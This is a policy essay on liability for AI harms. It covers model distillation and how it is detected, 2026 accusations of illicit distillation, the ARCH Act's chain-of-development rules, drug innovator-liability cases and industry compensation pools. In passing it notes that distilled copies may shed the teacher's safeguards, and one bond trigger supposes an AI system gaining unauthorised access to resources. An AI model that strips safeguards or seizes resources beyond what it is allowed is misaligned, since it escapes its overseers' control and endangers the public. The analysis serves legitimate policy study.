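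Releasing a finished model's weights passes on its abilities as well as the idea behind them. Another company can fine-tune the weights by training them further on a smaller set of examples. This usually changes the weights only a little, so experts who have both versions can compare them for signs that one came from the other. If the new model runs on a private server, they can examine only its answers.

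In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". The student can have a different design and share none of the teacher's weights, so comparing their files may not prove that one was trained on the other. A model can also start from one model's weights and be trained on another's outputs. The Chinese developer DeepSeek made several small models this way, starting with weights from Alibaba and Meta models and training them on the outputs of its own R1.

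Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model at once and can hide its origin by distilling it into a model with a different architecture.

Finally, risk can pass from one model to the next within a single company, because the new model may reuse the earlier one's weights, data or methods and inherit its flaws. The company holds all the records and owns both models, so victims need not divide the blame between the two models. Problems arise mainly when the company sells a model and the buyer develops it further.

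Distillation may pass on a model's dangerous capabilities more easily than its safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher model's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible, since a student model trained on answers to coding problems sees few examples of dangerous requests being refused.

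### Testing a model for distillation

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, found that examining a student model alone rarely reveals which teacher it was distilled from. They therefore compare the student's loss on each candidate teacher's text with the loss of an earlier version of the student. Loss is lower when a model predicts the text better. Suppose that, between the two versions, loss fell from 1.2 to 0.9 on text from teacher B, but only from 1.0 to 0.9 on text from teacher D. The larger drop makes B the likelier teacher.

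The method identified the right teacher out of four for all 19 students that the researchers had distilled themselves, and the right one out of ten for seven publicly released models. But when the researchers used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, the method didn't identify the right teacher for any of the seven.

A court would also need to know whether any of the candidates was the model's teacher, which is harder to establish. When the researchers calibrated their test without examples from the true teacher, it was right in only 46 of 76 cases. In 5 of 19 cases where they had removed the true teacher from the list, the test identified another model as the teacher. A list of suspects in a lawsuit could easily be incomplete in the same way. One of the researchers works for OpenAI, which has accused others of distilling its models, although the researchers describe their findings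 about real disputes as preliminary.

Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained their own models with and without a teacher model's reasoning to learn how to tell the two groups apart. Their test identified every distilled model, with a 2% false-positive rate. At that rate, investigators who tested 50 models that were not distilled would expect to flag one wrongly. The experiment was also limited to small models and a single teacher.

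A developer can prepare better evidence of distillation by watermarking its outputs. *TextSeal* (2026) found that student models inherit a watermarked teacher's bias towards certain words strongly enough to practically rule out chance. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) simulated a theft by distilling a watermarked model into one of a different design, and the watermark carried over. Its test flagged unmarked models slightly more often than the intended 1% of the time. The method in *Watermark Basins* (2026) can test a suspect model through its public interface alone, but the evidence weakens if the copier rewrites the teacher's text before training on it or fine-tunes the student afterwards.

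None of these tests measures how much a student gained from its teacher. In one of Rawat and colleagues' experiments, the correct teacher ranked first after only 32 training examples. A test that sensitive may prove that a student descends from a teacher that contributed almost nothing to the danger.

### What developers alleged in 2026

OpenAI told a US congressional committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek and others were using disguised distillation to "free-ride" on its investments, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

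Anthropic's evidence came largely from its own logs. It linked the accounts to MiniMax through technical details of their requests and matched the timing to MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. This is good circumstantial evidence, but the logs don't show what MiniMax did with the answers. Labs that get Claude's answers indirectly may also never appear in the logs. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes further campaigns by seven Chinese labs, says that some labs buy transcripts from companies that resell access to Claude.

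In September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names specific source models and the models allegedly distilled from them, such as Claude Fable 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. A court should not accept these lists without checking them. They include GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 came out.

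At the end of that month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). By late November, Moonshot had reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI and Anthropic were shutting it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). The practice extends beyond Chinese labs. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's outputs, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

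One rough estimate of how much distillation contributes comes from DeepSeek's researchers. CafeF's *Anthropic và OpenAI chặn chưng cất dữ liệu*, a Vietnamese report that cites The Information, says they expected the gap between the best American and Chinese models to grow to about nine months, from between three and six, if distillation stopped completely. On that estimate, distillation brings a Chinese model forward by three to six months. The teacher model's developer would have a hard time denying that it contributed to a disaster such a model caused a month after release, but if the disaster came a year later, the developer could argue that its rival would have caught up by then anyway.

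### How the ARCH Act follows a model's ancestry

The ARCH Act, a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, has the clearest existing rule for dividing liability between a model's ancestors and its maker. According to the institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), it applies when a frontier model has killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or done more than $1 billion of property damage. Deaths and injuries from all of one developer's models over twelve months are added together. If a model killed 60 people and its successor killed another 50 in the same year, the developer would be strictly liable.

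The bill's text defines the "chain of development" as the frontier developers whose work on the model, or on any predecessor, contributed to the abilities or the configuration that caused the harm. The chain includes:

- the developer of any base model from which the harmful model derives, whether by fine-tuning, distillation or another modification after training;
- any developer that substantially fine-tuned the model or improved its abilities;
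- any developer that released weights or "other technical artifacts" that enabled the harmful deployment.

It leaves out anyone whose contribution was too remote for a reasonable judge or jury to treat as a legal cause.

Under the bill, everyone in the chain is jointly and severally liable. If one developer pays the victims and seeks contribution from the others, the court divides the loss based on how much each developer's contribution to the model's abilities caused the harm, how much each shaped the configuration in which the harm happened, and how close each one's actions were to the harm in time and function. The bill sets no weights for these factors.

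Under a separate clause for open-weight releases, the developer is strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the weights, or from any model derived from them, for five years after the release. It isn't clear whether this clause ends the developer's liability after five years, because the general rule on chains has no time limit. If it does, a developer that releases its weights will eventually be free of liability, while one whose closed model is copied will not.

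The bill exempts companies that merely use, host, resell or build products on a model, as well as end users, universities and suppliers of data and software tools. To qualify, they must be independent of the developers in the chain. They remain liable under other laws.

All of this divides liability among the developers in one model's ancestry, not among rivals. If five unrelated models could have carried out an attack, the victim still has to prove which model's chain is liable. But the bill helps when the candidate models are related. Suppose investigators have narrowed the source to three equally likely models, two of which descend from developer B's weights. There is a 67% chance that B is in the harmful model's chain, which meets the ordinary standard of proof. B would owe the full loss, even though nobody knew which of the two descendants caused it.

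### A method, a release and a copy

Suppose A, a frontier developer, publishes a training method. B uses the method to train a model and releases the weights under a licence that forbids anyone to train another model on its outputs. C ignores the licence and distils B's model into its own. Two years after B's release, C's model causes $2 billion of property damage. C has only $200 million that victims can collect.

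A is probably not in the chain. It contributed to what C's model can do, but it did not design, train or release that model or any predecessor. However, a court might apply the phrase "other technical artifacts" to code published with the paper, which could bring A into the chain.

B is in the chain because the bill names distillation and makes no exception for copying without permission. B would still be in the chain if it had kept its model closed and C had used fake accounts to distill it, or had stolen the weights and fine-tuned them.

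To divide the $2 billion loss, experts could train a second version of C's model without B's outputs. If C's model completes 40% of test attacks and the second version completes 28%, B's outputs account for 12 of the 40 percentage points, or 30%. B's share of the loss is therefore $600 million and C's is $1.4 billion. Retraining a large model would be expensive, though perhaps not compared with a loss of this size.

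| Rule | B pays | C pays | Victims lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the maker of the harmful model is liable | $0 | $200 million | $1.8 billion |
| Several liability along the chain | $600 million | $200 million | $1.2 billion |
| ARCH Act, if C counts as a frontier developer | $1.8 billion | $200 million | $0 |
| ARCH Act, if C does not | $2 billion | $0 | $0 |

The result in the last row is a serious flaw. Under the bill, a frontier developer must have conducted or directed a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations *and* have a frontier model. Copiers use distillation to save computing power, so C may never have reached the threshold. It would then be exempt, while B, whose licence it broke, would owe all the damages. Victims could still sue C for negligence, but they would have little need to. The institute's own summary instead describes the threshold as a condition for the model. On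 that reading, C's model might not count as a frontier model, and nobody would be liable under the bill.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a companion bill, avoids the problem by covering a company that has conducted such a training run *or* has a frontier model, so C would be liable. It also extends liability to distributors and deployers, but only for defective models, and it excuses a developer who proves that someone else's unforeseeable alteration of the model caused the harm. B could argue that distillation was such an alteration, but it would struggle to show that this was unforeseeable after the accusations of 2026.

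### Innovator liability for copied drugs

American courts have already had to decide whether the originator of a product should pay for harm from a copy. When a drug's patent expires, other companies can sell generic copies, and federal law generally requires them to use the same warnings as the brand-name version. Some courts therefore hold the brand-name manufacturer liable for inadequate warnings even if the patient took only the generic, a rule known as innovator liability.

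Elizabeth Conte developed an incurable movement disorder after taking a generic stomach drug for nearly four years. In *Conte v. Wyeth* (2008), a California appeals court let her sue Wyeth, which sold the brand-name version, Reglan. The court reasoned that Wyeth should have foreseen that doctors would rely on its information when they prescribed either version. Conte had to prove that Wyeth had been careless about what it told doctors, because it was not strictly liable for other companies' pills.

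The Supreme Court of California extended this reasoning in *T.H. v. Novartis* (2017). Twins alleged that generic terbutaline, which their mother took in 2007 to delay premature labour, had damaged their developing brains. Novartis had sold its rights to the brand-name drug in 2001. By four votes to three, the court allowed a claim that Novartis should have corrected the drug's warning before the sale, because it could have foreseen that the buyer would leave it unchanged. A developer that sells a flawed model along with misleading test results might face a similar argument if the buyer's successor model does harm years later.

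Most courts have rejected innovator liability, which holds a brand-name drug company liable for injuries caused by generic copies of its drug. A federal appeals court rejected it in *Foster v. American Home Products* (1994), partly because the brand-name company had paid to develop the drug while the generic company profited from copying it. The supreme courts of Iowa, in *Huck v. Wyeth* (2014), and West Virginia, in *McNair v. Johnson & Johnson* (2018), also refused to hold a company liable for a product it had neither made nor sold. Alabama's supreme court accepted innovator liability, but the legislature overturned its decision in 2015. Massachusetts took a middle position in *Rafferty v. Merck* (2018), holding the brand-name company liable only if it was reckless.

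The California cases are a weak precedent for holding B liable. A generic manufacturer has to repeat the originator's warning, and the US Supreme Court held in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) that patients cannot sue it for failing to change the wording. The originator may therefore be the only company that could have prevented the injury and that the patient can sue. In the AI case, B cannot correct C's model, but C can test it and add whatever safeguards it likes, and victims can sue C for failing to do so.

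The precedent fits better when the harm comes from what a developer says. If B claimed in a published safety report that its weights could not help anyone build a weapon, knowing this was false, and another company relied on the report when it released a fine-tuned version, B would be in much the same position as Wyeth. Liability would depend on B's own carelessness or dishonesty, so it would be far narrower than the ARCH Act's strict liability.

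### What openness would cost, and what an unwilling source should owe

Charging developers for harm from models that build on their work could discourage research that reduces overall risk. Suppose developer B can publish a safety technique that lowers each of two rivals' annual risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.15%. That prevents $1 billion of expected harm a year. But the paper also helps a third company build a more capable model, which raises that company's annual risk by 0.01 percentage points and adds $100 million of expected harm. The net benefit to society is $900 million a year. If B had to pay for the harm and received nothing for the benefit, it would not publish.

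The ARCH Act would probably not charge B for the paper alone, but safety researchers often publish code so others can check their results. A legislature should therefore state that publishing research and the code needed to reproduce it does not put anyone in the chain. It could make an exception for code that is itself a dangerous tool. The exemption for universities is not enough, because frontier developers do much of the research on their own models.

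Releasing weights is different, because B hands over a working model and can test before release what that model does without its safeguards. Making B pay a share of the foreseeable harm from models derived from the one it released seems fair to me, if the court also considers how the release helped defenders. Joint and several liability goes further, because B could have to pay the full damages, including the share owed by any company that modified its model.

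A developer whose model is copied without its consent is less to blame for the copies, but it still bears some responsibility because it is often the only company that can stop the copying. CafeF reports Anthropic's claim that, by October, its new restrictions had cut the data taken from Claude through illicit distillation by 90% to 99%. If precautions work that well, a developer that takes none shares the blame. Hilbert would divide responsibility according to how far each party's intentions shaped the harmful output, which would leave a developer that tried to prevent copying with a small share. The companion bill similarly tells courts to consider a developer's information security and access controls when they decide whether a model was defective.

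A negligence rule with several liability would suit these cases best. If B had verified its customers' identities, watched for accounts with implausibly heavy use and protected its weights, it would owe nothing for C's unauthorised copy. If it had ignored obvious signs of copying, it would owe its own $600 million but not C's share. Victims would recover less than under the ARCH Act, as the table shows. A government that found this unacceptable would have to make up the difference another way.

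Some precautions against distillation have drawbacks. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the agencies' suggestions, including giving suspected copiers shallower reasoning or quietly switching them to a weaker model. If the developer mistook an honest researcher for a copier, the researcher might publish wrong conclusions about the model's safety. Hiding the reasoning from everyone would also prevent outsiders from using Rawat and colleagues' test unless a court ordered the developer to hand the reasoning over.

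The ARCH Act would also discourage developers from looking for copies of their models and reporting them. At present, a developer that discovers a copy has good reason to announce it. Under the bill, the announcement would be evidence that the developer belongs in the copy's chain of development and may owe the full cost of any catastrophe, so a lawyer would advise it to stop looking. A legislature could avoid this by protecting developers from liability for copies they promptly report, as long as they had taken reasonable precautions against copying.

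## Industry-funded compensation pools

An industry-funded compensation pool pays victims without requiring proof of which member caused the harm. AI developers would have less reason to hide a copied model or avoid keeping logs under such a pool, because victims could collect without tracing the model to its source.

In the hospital example, the attackers used one of three open-weight models and did $20 million of damage. A pool could pay the hospital as soon as it proved that the attack had needed an AI model. If the members had paid in advance, the money would be available even if one of the three developers had since gone bankrupt. Members who paid only after a loss could use the money in the meantime, but somebody would then have to collect it from them. The hospital might have to give up its right to sue in return for payment, or the pool might take over that right and sue the developer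 itself.

American law already contains several such schemes, and few of them charge members according to how dangerous they are.

| Scheme | What members pay | When they pay | Does the charge follow danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors | Up to about $158 million per reactor | After an accident | No |
| Nuclear suppliers (not in force by early 2025) | A share set by a "risk-informed" formula | After an accident abroad | Roughly |
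| Vaccines | 75 cents per dose for each disease | Before | Not since 1997 |
| Oil | 9 cents a barrel (rate set through 2025) | Before | No |
| Bank deposits | 2.5 to 42 cents a year per $100 of a large bank's assessment base | Before | Yes |
| Fossil fuels in New York | A share of $75 billion, set by past emissions | After | Yes, but only for the past |

### Nuclear reactors

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to limit the new industry's liability for a nuclear accident and ensure that victims could collect up to that limit. Each plant must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, operators split the excess equally among all large reactors, paying up to about $158 million for each. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* counts 95 reactors in the pool, including a closed one at San Onofre in California.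 The insurance, the pool and a possible 5% surcharge total about $16.3 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether victims receive more.

If a reactor accident does $5 billion of damage, the plant's own insurance pays $500 million and the owners of the 95 reactors pay the rest, about $47 million per reactor. Victims can still sue, but they don't have to find out whether a builder or a pump manufacturer was at fault, because the reactor's owner takes on all the liability. After a severe release, the owner must also waive most of its legal defences. Victims still have to prove that the radiation harmed them.

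The equal charge gives an owner almost no reason to run its reactor more safely than others do. If an accident uses up the whole pool, an owner with one reactor pays about 1% of the compensation, even if the accident happened at that reactor. The owner would probably lose the reactor too, which gives it another reason to be careful. An AI developer whose model helps to destroy a power grid may lose no equipment of its own, so the same charge would leave it with a weaker incentive.

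After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, reactor owners set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Friedman expects shared liability to produce this kind of monitoring among AI developers. But the industry's compensation pool could then charge owners only $5 million per reactor. Fear of tighter regulation, and of what a second accident would do to the whole industry, seems a likelier motive than shared liability.

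The pool has never charged its members, because no accident has cost more than private insurance covers. Three Mile Island, the most expensive, cost insurers about $71 million. A worse accident could easily exceed the limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that the Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has cost more than $90 billion in damages to the public. The American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion. Operators also pay at most $24.7 million a year per reactor, so collecting the full charge would take more than six years. Critics call the limit a subsidy, because operators don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents they might cause.

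### The formula for nuclear suppliers

The United States also belongs to a treaty under which member countries help compensate the victims of a nuclear accident in any one of them. In 2007 Congress decided that American companies that supply foreign reactors should pay the country's contribution, and told the Department of Energy to divide it among them using a formula that took risk into account.

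The department's proposal in the Federal Register (2014) offered two formulas. One listed individual goods and services and gave each a weight of 2 or 1, depending on how likely it was to lead to a claim after an accident. The other based the weights on the part of the nuclear industry a supplier served. Both capped what any supplier could owe and exempted small suppliers.

Suppliers objected that nobody had the data to measure these risks, and that a valve maker might never learn whether its valves had ended up in a foreign reactor. In response to the second objection, the department chose to charge only the final supplier, which held the export licence and could negotiate with its subcontractors over who bore the cost. An AI pool could likewise charge the developer of the finished model and let it bargain with the companies whose work it had used. This would not work with open weights,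 because a developer that downloads them usually has no contract to renegotiate.

Before the Department of Energy proposed any rule, the nuclear industry's trade association, NEI (2010), urged it to consider the harm to American suppliers. The department's docket lists sixteen sets of comments on the 2014 proposal and five requests for more time. In 2016 the department proposed to collect more data, and companies asked for more time to comment on that too. Pillsbury (2021), a law firm that advises nuclear companies, thought the statute so ambiguous that it might cover any business that had ever sold a product or service to a foreign nuclear plant. It suggested that suppliers press Congress to remove or replace the scheme. In February 2025, more than seventeen years after Congress asked for the formula, the Congressional Research Service still described it as under development.

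All this was over a bill that the department estimated at $70 million to $150 million, less than a single American reactor might owe under Price-Anderson. The equal charge on reactors is a poor measure of danger, but it is already in place. A legislature that wants a risk-weighted AI pool should probably write at least a simple formula into the statute, to apply until the regulator produces a better one.

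### Vaccines and oil

Congress created the vaccine fund in 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. Buyers in effect pay for it through a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease that a vaccine prevents, so the tax on the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is $2.25. A claimant files against the government in a special court. If her injury appears on an official table and began within the time listed there, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise she must prove causation, but she never has to prove that the manufacturer was careless. She must apply to the fund before suing a manufacturer, but she can reject the fund's award and sue. Since *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), she cannot argue in that lawsuit that the vaccine's design was defective.

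The tax originally varied with the risk of each vaccine. It was $4.56 a dose for the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus, which accounted for many of the claims, and 29 cents for the polio vaccine. Congress replaced these rates with the flat charge in 1997. Even the old rates were set by type of vaccine rather than by manufacturer, so a company that made its own version safer would not have paid less.

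The oil spill fund has charged a flat tax of 9 cents on each barrel, the rate Congress set through the end of 2025, regardless of how safely the company shipping the oil operates. A victim normally claims first from the company that spilled the oil. If that company does not settle within 90 days, the victim can sue it or ask the fund to pay. If the fund pays, it then tries to recover the money from the company. The fund also covers spills that nobody can trace, which makes it the closest parallel to an attack in which the AI model used is unknown.

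Tanker spills became much rarer after Congress created this system in 1990, but the tax probably contributed little to the decline. The same law required tankers to have double hulls and made their owners liable for more of the damage. A fund with a flat charge can still be good for victims if something else makes companies careful.

### Banks that pay for risk

When a bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays depositors up to a limit, and they don't have to prove anything about why it failed. Since 1993, the FDIC has charged banks premiums based on risk. These premiums depend on supervisors' ratings and on measures such as a bank's capital and its reliance on unstable funding. Under the rates adopted for 2023, a large bank pays between 2.5 and 42 cents a year for every $100 of its assessment base, which is roughly its assets minus its capital. A bank with a base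 of $100 billion would pay between $25 million and $420 million a year.

A difference of $395 million is large enough to influence a bank's decisions, but risk pricing has worked unevenly. From 1996 to 2006 more than nine in ten banks paid nothing, because the fund had reached its target and the law barred the FDIC from charging banks with good ratings. The financial crisis pushed the fund's balance below zero in 2009, and the FDIC made banks pay three years' premiums in advance when many could least afford it. Ratings can also be wrong about a bank's risk, as with Signature Bank, which had a satisfactory rating almost until it failed in 2023.

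Changing the base on which a levy is charged seems to affect conduct, though not always in the way regulators want. In 2011 the FDIC began charging banks for most of their borrowing instead of only their domestic deposits. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that American banks then relied less on the kinds of borrowing that had become more expensive, while some of the business moved to branches of foreign banks that did not pay the charge. An AI pool that covered only American developers could likewise shift some business to foreign developers.

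### Fossil fuel companies in Vermont and New York

In 2024 Vermont and New York passed climate superfund laws, which charge large fossil fuel companies for the cost of adapting to climate change. Each company's bill depends on the greenhouse gases from the fuel it extracted or refined over roughly the past 25 years, and only companies responsible for more than a billion tonnes have to pay. Neither state has to prove that a specific company's fuel caused a specific flood. New York fixed the total at $75 billion over 25 years, while Vermont told its treasurer to work out what climate change had cost the state.

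Emissions are a better basis for charges than sales of products that differ in danger. But the laws charge for fuel already burned, so a company cannot lower its bill by changing what it does now. The laws might deter future emissions if companies came to expect more such laws. A fund that charged AI developers for past releases would have the same weakness.

The laws quickly drew lawsuits. The US Chamber of Commerce and the American Petroleum Institute sued Vermont in December 2024. West Virginia led 22 states in a lawsuit against New York in February 2025, and the federal government sued both Vermont and New York that May. The challengers argue mainly that federal law, not state law, governs emissions that cross borders, and that penalising companies for conduct that was lawful at the time is unconstitutional. AI models also cross borders, so a state that set up its own AI fund should expect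 a similar challenge. It could avoid the complaint about past conduct by charging only for future releases.

### Three proposals for AI

Trout's state-backed insurance would charge developers a fee for each large training run, in proportion to the run's estimated risk. Suppose the developer from the earlier example, which could halve its risk for $500 million a year, has one such run each year. The precaution would lower its annual fee from $2 billion to $1 billion, so the developer would take it, even though it has assets of only $300 billion. Charging the fee in advance avoids the judgment-proof problem because the developer pays for the whole risk while it still has the money.

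The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, some of whom work for the developers. To encourage honest answers, Trout suggests the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and also predicts what the others will say. An answer scores higher if it is more common than the group predicted. Suppose 30% of experts choose the highest risk band and the group had predicted 20%. That answer scores ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41. A lower band that 50% choose, when the group had predicted 60%, scores ln(0.50/0.60), or about −0.18. Experts earn separate points for accurate predictions. People tend to think their own view is more common than others think it is, so in theory each expert scores best by answering honestly.

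The method can reveal what experts believe, but those beliefs may be wrong. It also assumes that the experts don't coordinate. Five developers that all want lower fees could easily agree to give low answers, so the government would need to include many outside experts in the survey.

Trout would spend the fees on safety research, using a formula that favours projects with broad support. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If five developers each give $1 million, the project receives $25 million, of which $20 million comes from the fund. If one developer gives $5 million alone, the fund adds nothing. The formula directs more money to research that helps the whole industry, which individual companies have little reason to pay for.

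AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes raising compensation money from investors through catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put money into a separate company, which would hold it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them high interest. If a defined catastrophe happened, the investors would lose some or all of their money, which would go towards compensation. Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge that depended on an independent safety index.

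How the bond defines a catastrophe matters a great deal for victims who cannot identify the model that harmed them. A bond that pays only when a court holds the developer liable does not help them. A bond that pays when a measurable event occurs, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a certain quantity of resources, is faster, but the event may be a poor sign of the harm done. If the bond instead paid when AI-related losses across the industry passed a set total, no one would have to identify the developer, though someone would still have to decide which losses were due to AI. AI Frontiers concedes that this spreads the cost of one company's failure over all of them and relies on the safety surcharge to make up for it.

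Hilbert suggests the vaccine tax and the nuclear pool as models for cases in which many companies were involved in one AI system and nobody can prove how much each contributed. He notes that about 60% of the vaccine fund's awards are settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. He presents such a fund as a supplement to fault-based liability. This is sensible, because neither model charges a company more for taking less care.

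### What $100 billion of cover would cost

Suppose Congress required the five developers in Epoch AI's estimates to provide $100 billion of coverage between them. AI Frontiers assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and want a return of 10% to 14%. At the midpoint of 12%, the coverage would cost $12 billion a year.

The table divides this bill first equally and then by computing power. The last column shows what each developer would pay if testers judged it alone to be twice as dangerous for its size. The weights of 1 and 2 are as crude as the Department of Energy's, and they don't represent a judgement about any of these companies.

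| Developer | Equal shares | By computing power | By computing power, with double weight for this developer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $2.4 billion | $3.4 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Google DeepMind | $2.4 billion | $3.1 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Anthropic | $2.4 billion | $2.3 billion | $3.9 billion |
| Meta | $2.4 billion | $2.0 billion | $3.4 billion |
| SpaceXAI | $2.4 billion | $1.2 billion | $2.2 billion |

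With equal shares, no developer saves money by becoming safer. With the weights, OpenAI would save about $1.9 billion a year by lowering its weight from 2 to 1. But the total is fixed, so its four competitors would pay that $1.9 billion instead, which would give them a reason to dispute the new rating.

The FDIC's method avoids this by setting a rate instead of a total. The same $12 billion is roughly $2,000 a year for each H100-equivalent, the unit of computing power in Epoch AI's estimates. If the rate were $2,000 for a developer with a weight of 1 and $4,000 for one with a weight of 2, OpenAI would save about $3.5 billion a year by lowering its weight from 2 to 1, and nobody else's bill would change. The fund would also collect more when the industry became more dangerous, which is when it would need more money.

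Cover from investors is expensive. If the expected loss is 2%, the developers would pay $10 billion to $14 billion a year for protection against an average loss of $2 billion. There may also be too few investors. AI Frontiers estimates that the market could start at $350 million to $500 million and might grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years, which is at most a twentieth of the cover in this example.

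A charge levied after a catastrophe, as under Price-Anderson, would cost developers nothing in other years. Under equal shares, each developer would owe $20 billion, or about $3.1 billion a year if payments were spread over roughly six years, as they are for reactors. Companies with tens of billions of dollars in revenue could probably pay this if the catastrophe had not ruined their business. However, a disaster that turned customers and investors against AI would hurt all five developers at once, as the financial crisis hurt the banks. A government could lend the fund money to pay victims immediately and recover it over time. The FDIC can already borrow up to $100 billion from the Treasury in a similar way.

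### Pools and market-share lawsuits

Pools usually pay faster than lawsuits. At Three Mile Island, insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, while New York's highest court did not decide who owed what to DES daughters until 1989, eighteen years after doctors had linked the drug to cancer. But speed depends on how much remains in dispute. The last Three Mile Island lawsuits ended only in 2003, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Even a fund that paid without identifying a developer would have to decide whether AI had caused the loss, and victims of ordinary cyberattacks would have an incentive to claim that it had.

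A pool also saves the cost of working out market shares in every lawsuit, because a regulator sets the contributions once for all claims. Companies then argue over their contributions in the legislature instead of in court, and winning can save them a lot of money. Price-Anderson counts a power station made up of several small reactors as one reactor, within certain limits. A plant with six 120-megawatt units could therefore owe $165.9 million after an accident instead of nearly $1 billion. Reactors below 100 megawatts pay nothing into the shared layer. AI developers would lobby in the same way over what counts as one model, or over the size at which a developer has to join. The vaccine tax lost its link to danger, and most banks paid no premium for a decade. A court chooses its apportionment base without pressure from lobbyists, but it usually does so after the loss, when companies can no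 longer adjust their conduct.

A pool with equal contributions deters less effectively than market-share liability, which at least charges a company more if it sells more of a dangerous product. A pool with risk-based fees could deter more effectively than either if the fees accurately reflect risk.

Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, doubt that insurance alone is enough. They argue that a company that does not expect to be liable has no reason to insure against harm to others. Requiring it to buy a policy does not solve the problem, because the insurer would base the premium on the claims it expected to pay, not on the harm the company might cause. Suppose a developer causes $1 billion of expected harm a year, but victims can prove their case for only a tenth of it. A fair premium is then about $100 million, so a precaution that halves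 the harm saves the developer only $50 million while preventing $500 million of harm.

This is a strong argument against compulsory liability insurance where victims cannot identify the developer. It is weaker against a pool that owes victims money by statute, whether or not anyone is liable. The pool would also pay for the untraceable harm, so its fees could reflect the full $1 billion. But no insurer with its own money at stake would check those fees. Weil and Arnold consider a tax on AI risk impractical because nobody can measure the risk in advance, and the same objection applies to Trout's fee.

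A related dispute is over what developers should get in return. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) see the nuclear liability cap as a possible model for AI, because a cap could persuade developers to accept strict documentation of their safety work. They acknowledge that a cap does not limit the actual damage. Weil and Arnold warn that protecting developers from lawsuits in exchange for light requirements would remove their reason to take any precaution the rules did not list.

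An AI pool modeled on the oil spill fund could pay victims promptly without giving developers that protection. It could pay the hospital its $20 million, take over the hospital's claim and hire experts to trace the model. If they traced it and the developer had been careless, the pool would recover the money from the developer. A pool handling hundreds of attacks could also find patterns that no single victim would see, such as the same model's style in several attacks. If the pool could not trace the model, the industry would bear the loss.

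A $100 billion pool would cover only a tenth of the losses from a $1 trillion catastrophe, and early claimants might use up the money before others had filed. To prevent this, Price-Anderson requires a federal court to approve a plan for who gets paid first once payments pass 15% of the funds. An AI pool would need a similar rule, and the government would have to decide how much of the remaining $900 billion to pay.

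## Objections to making developers pay for harm they may not have caused

A compensation pool can charge a developer without anyone claiming that the developer harmed the victim, but an order to pay damages normally rests on that claim. Many lawyers and philosophers therefore object to share-based liability even where it would compensate victims and discourage carelessness.

### One doer and one sufferer

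One objection comes from corrective justice, which Aristotle described as restoring equality between two people after one has wronged the other. In *The Special Morality of Tort Law*, Weinrib (1989) builds on Aristotle and Kant to argue that tort law treats doing harm and suffering it as a single unit, so the victim's right to payment and the wrongdoer's duty to pay come from the same event. On this view, causation explains why a particular drug company owes a particular victim, because it connects the two. The company's ability to insure itself and the victim's need for money don't explain this, because each is a fact about only one of them.

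The philosopher Jules Coleman at first held a looser view, based on the principle that wrongful gains and losses should be eliminated. Perry calls this the annulment theory in *The Moral Foundations of Tort Law*. The principle gives a reason to compensate a DES daughter, because her loss is wrongful whichever company caused it, but it does not determine which company should pay.

Arthur Ripstein and Benjamin Zipursky think corrective justice can support market-share liability for DES. As Geistfeld summarises their argument, they require a completed wrong, meaning the company must actually have injured somebody. A large DES manufacturer almost certainly had. It could not admit that it had harmed some of the daughters of women who took the drug and then deny harming each one who sued. Basing liability on market share also kept the manufacturer's total payments close to the harm it had done.

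### Where payments average out

The objection is weaker when there are many separate harms. Suppose a company sold a fifth of the drug DES, and 10,000 daughters of women who took the drug fell ill. The company probably harmed about 2,000 of them, and chance would typically move the true number by only 40 or so, or 2%. If it pays a fifth of every daughter's loss, it pays roughly what it owes, though partly to the wrong people, so the objection to charging it is fairly mild.

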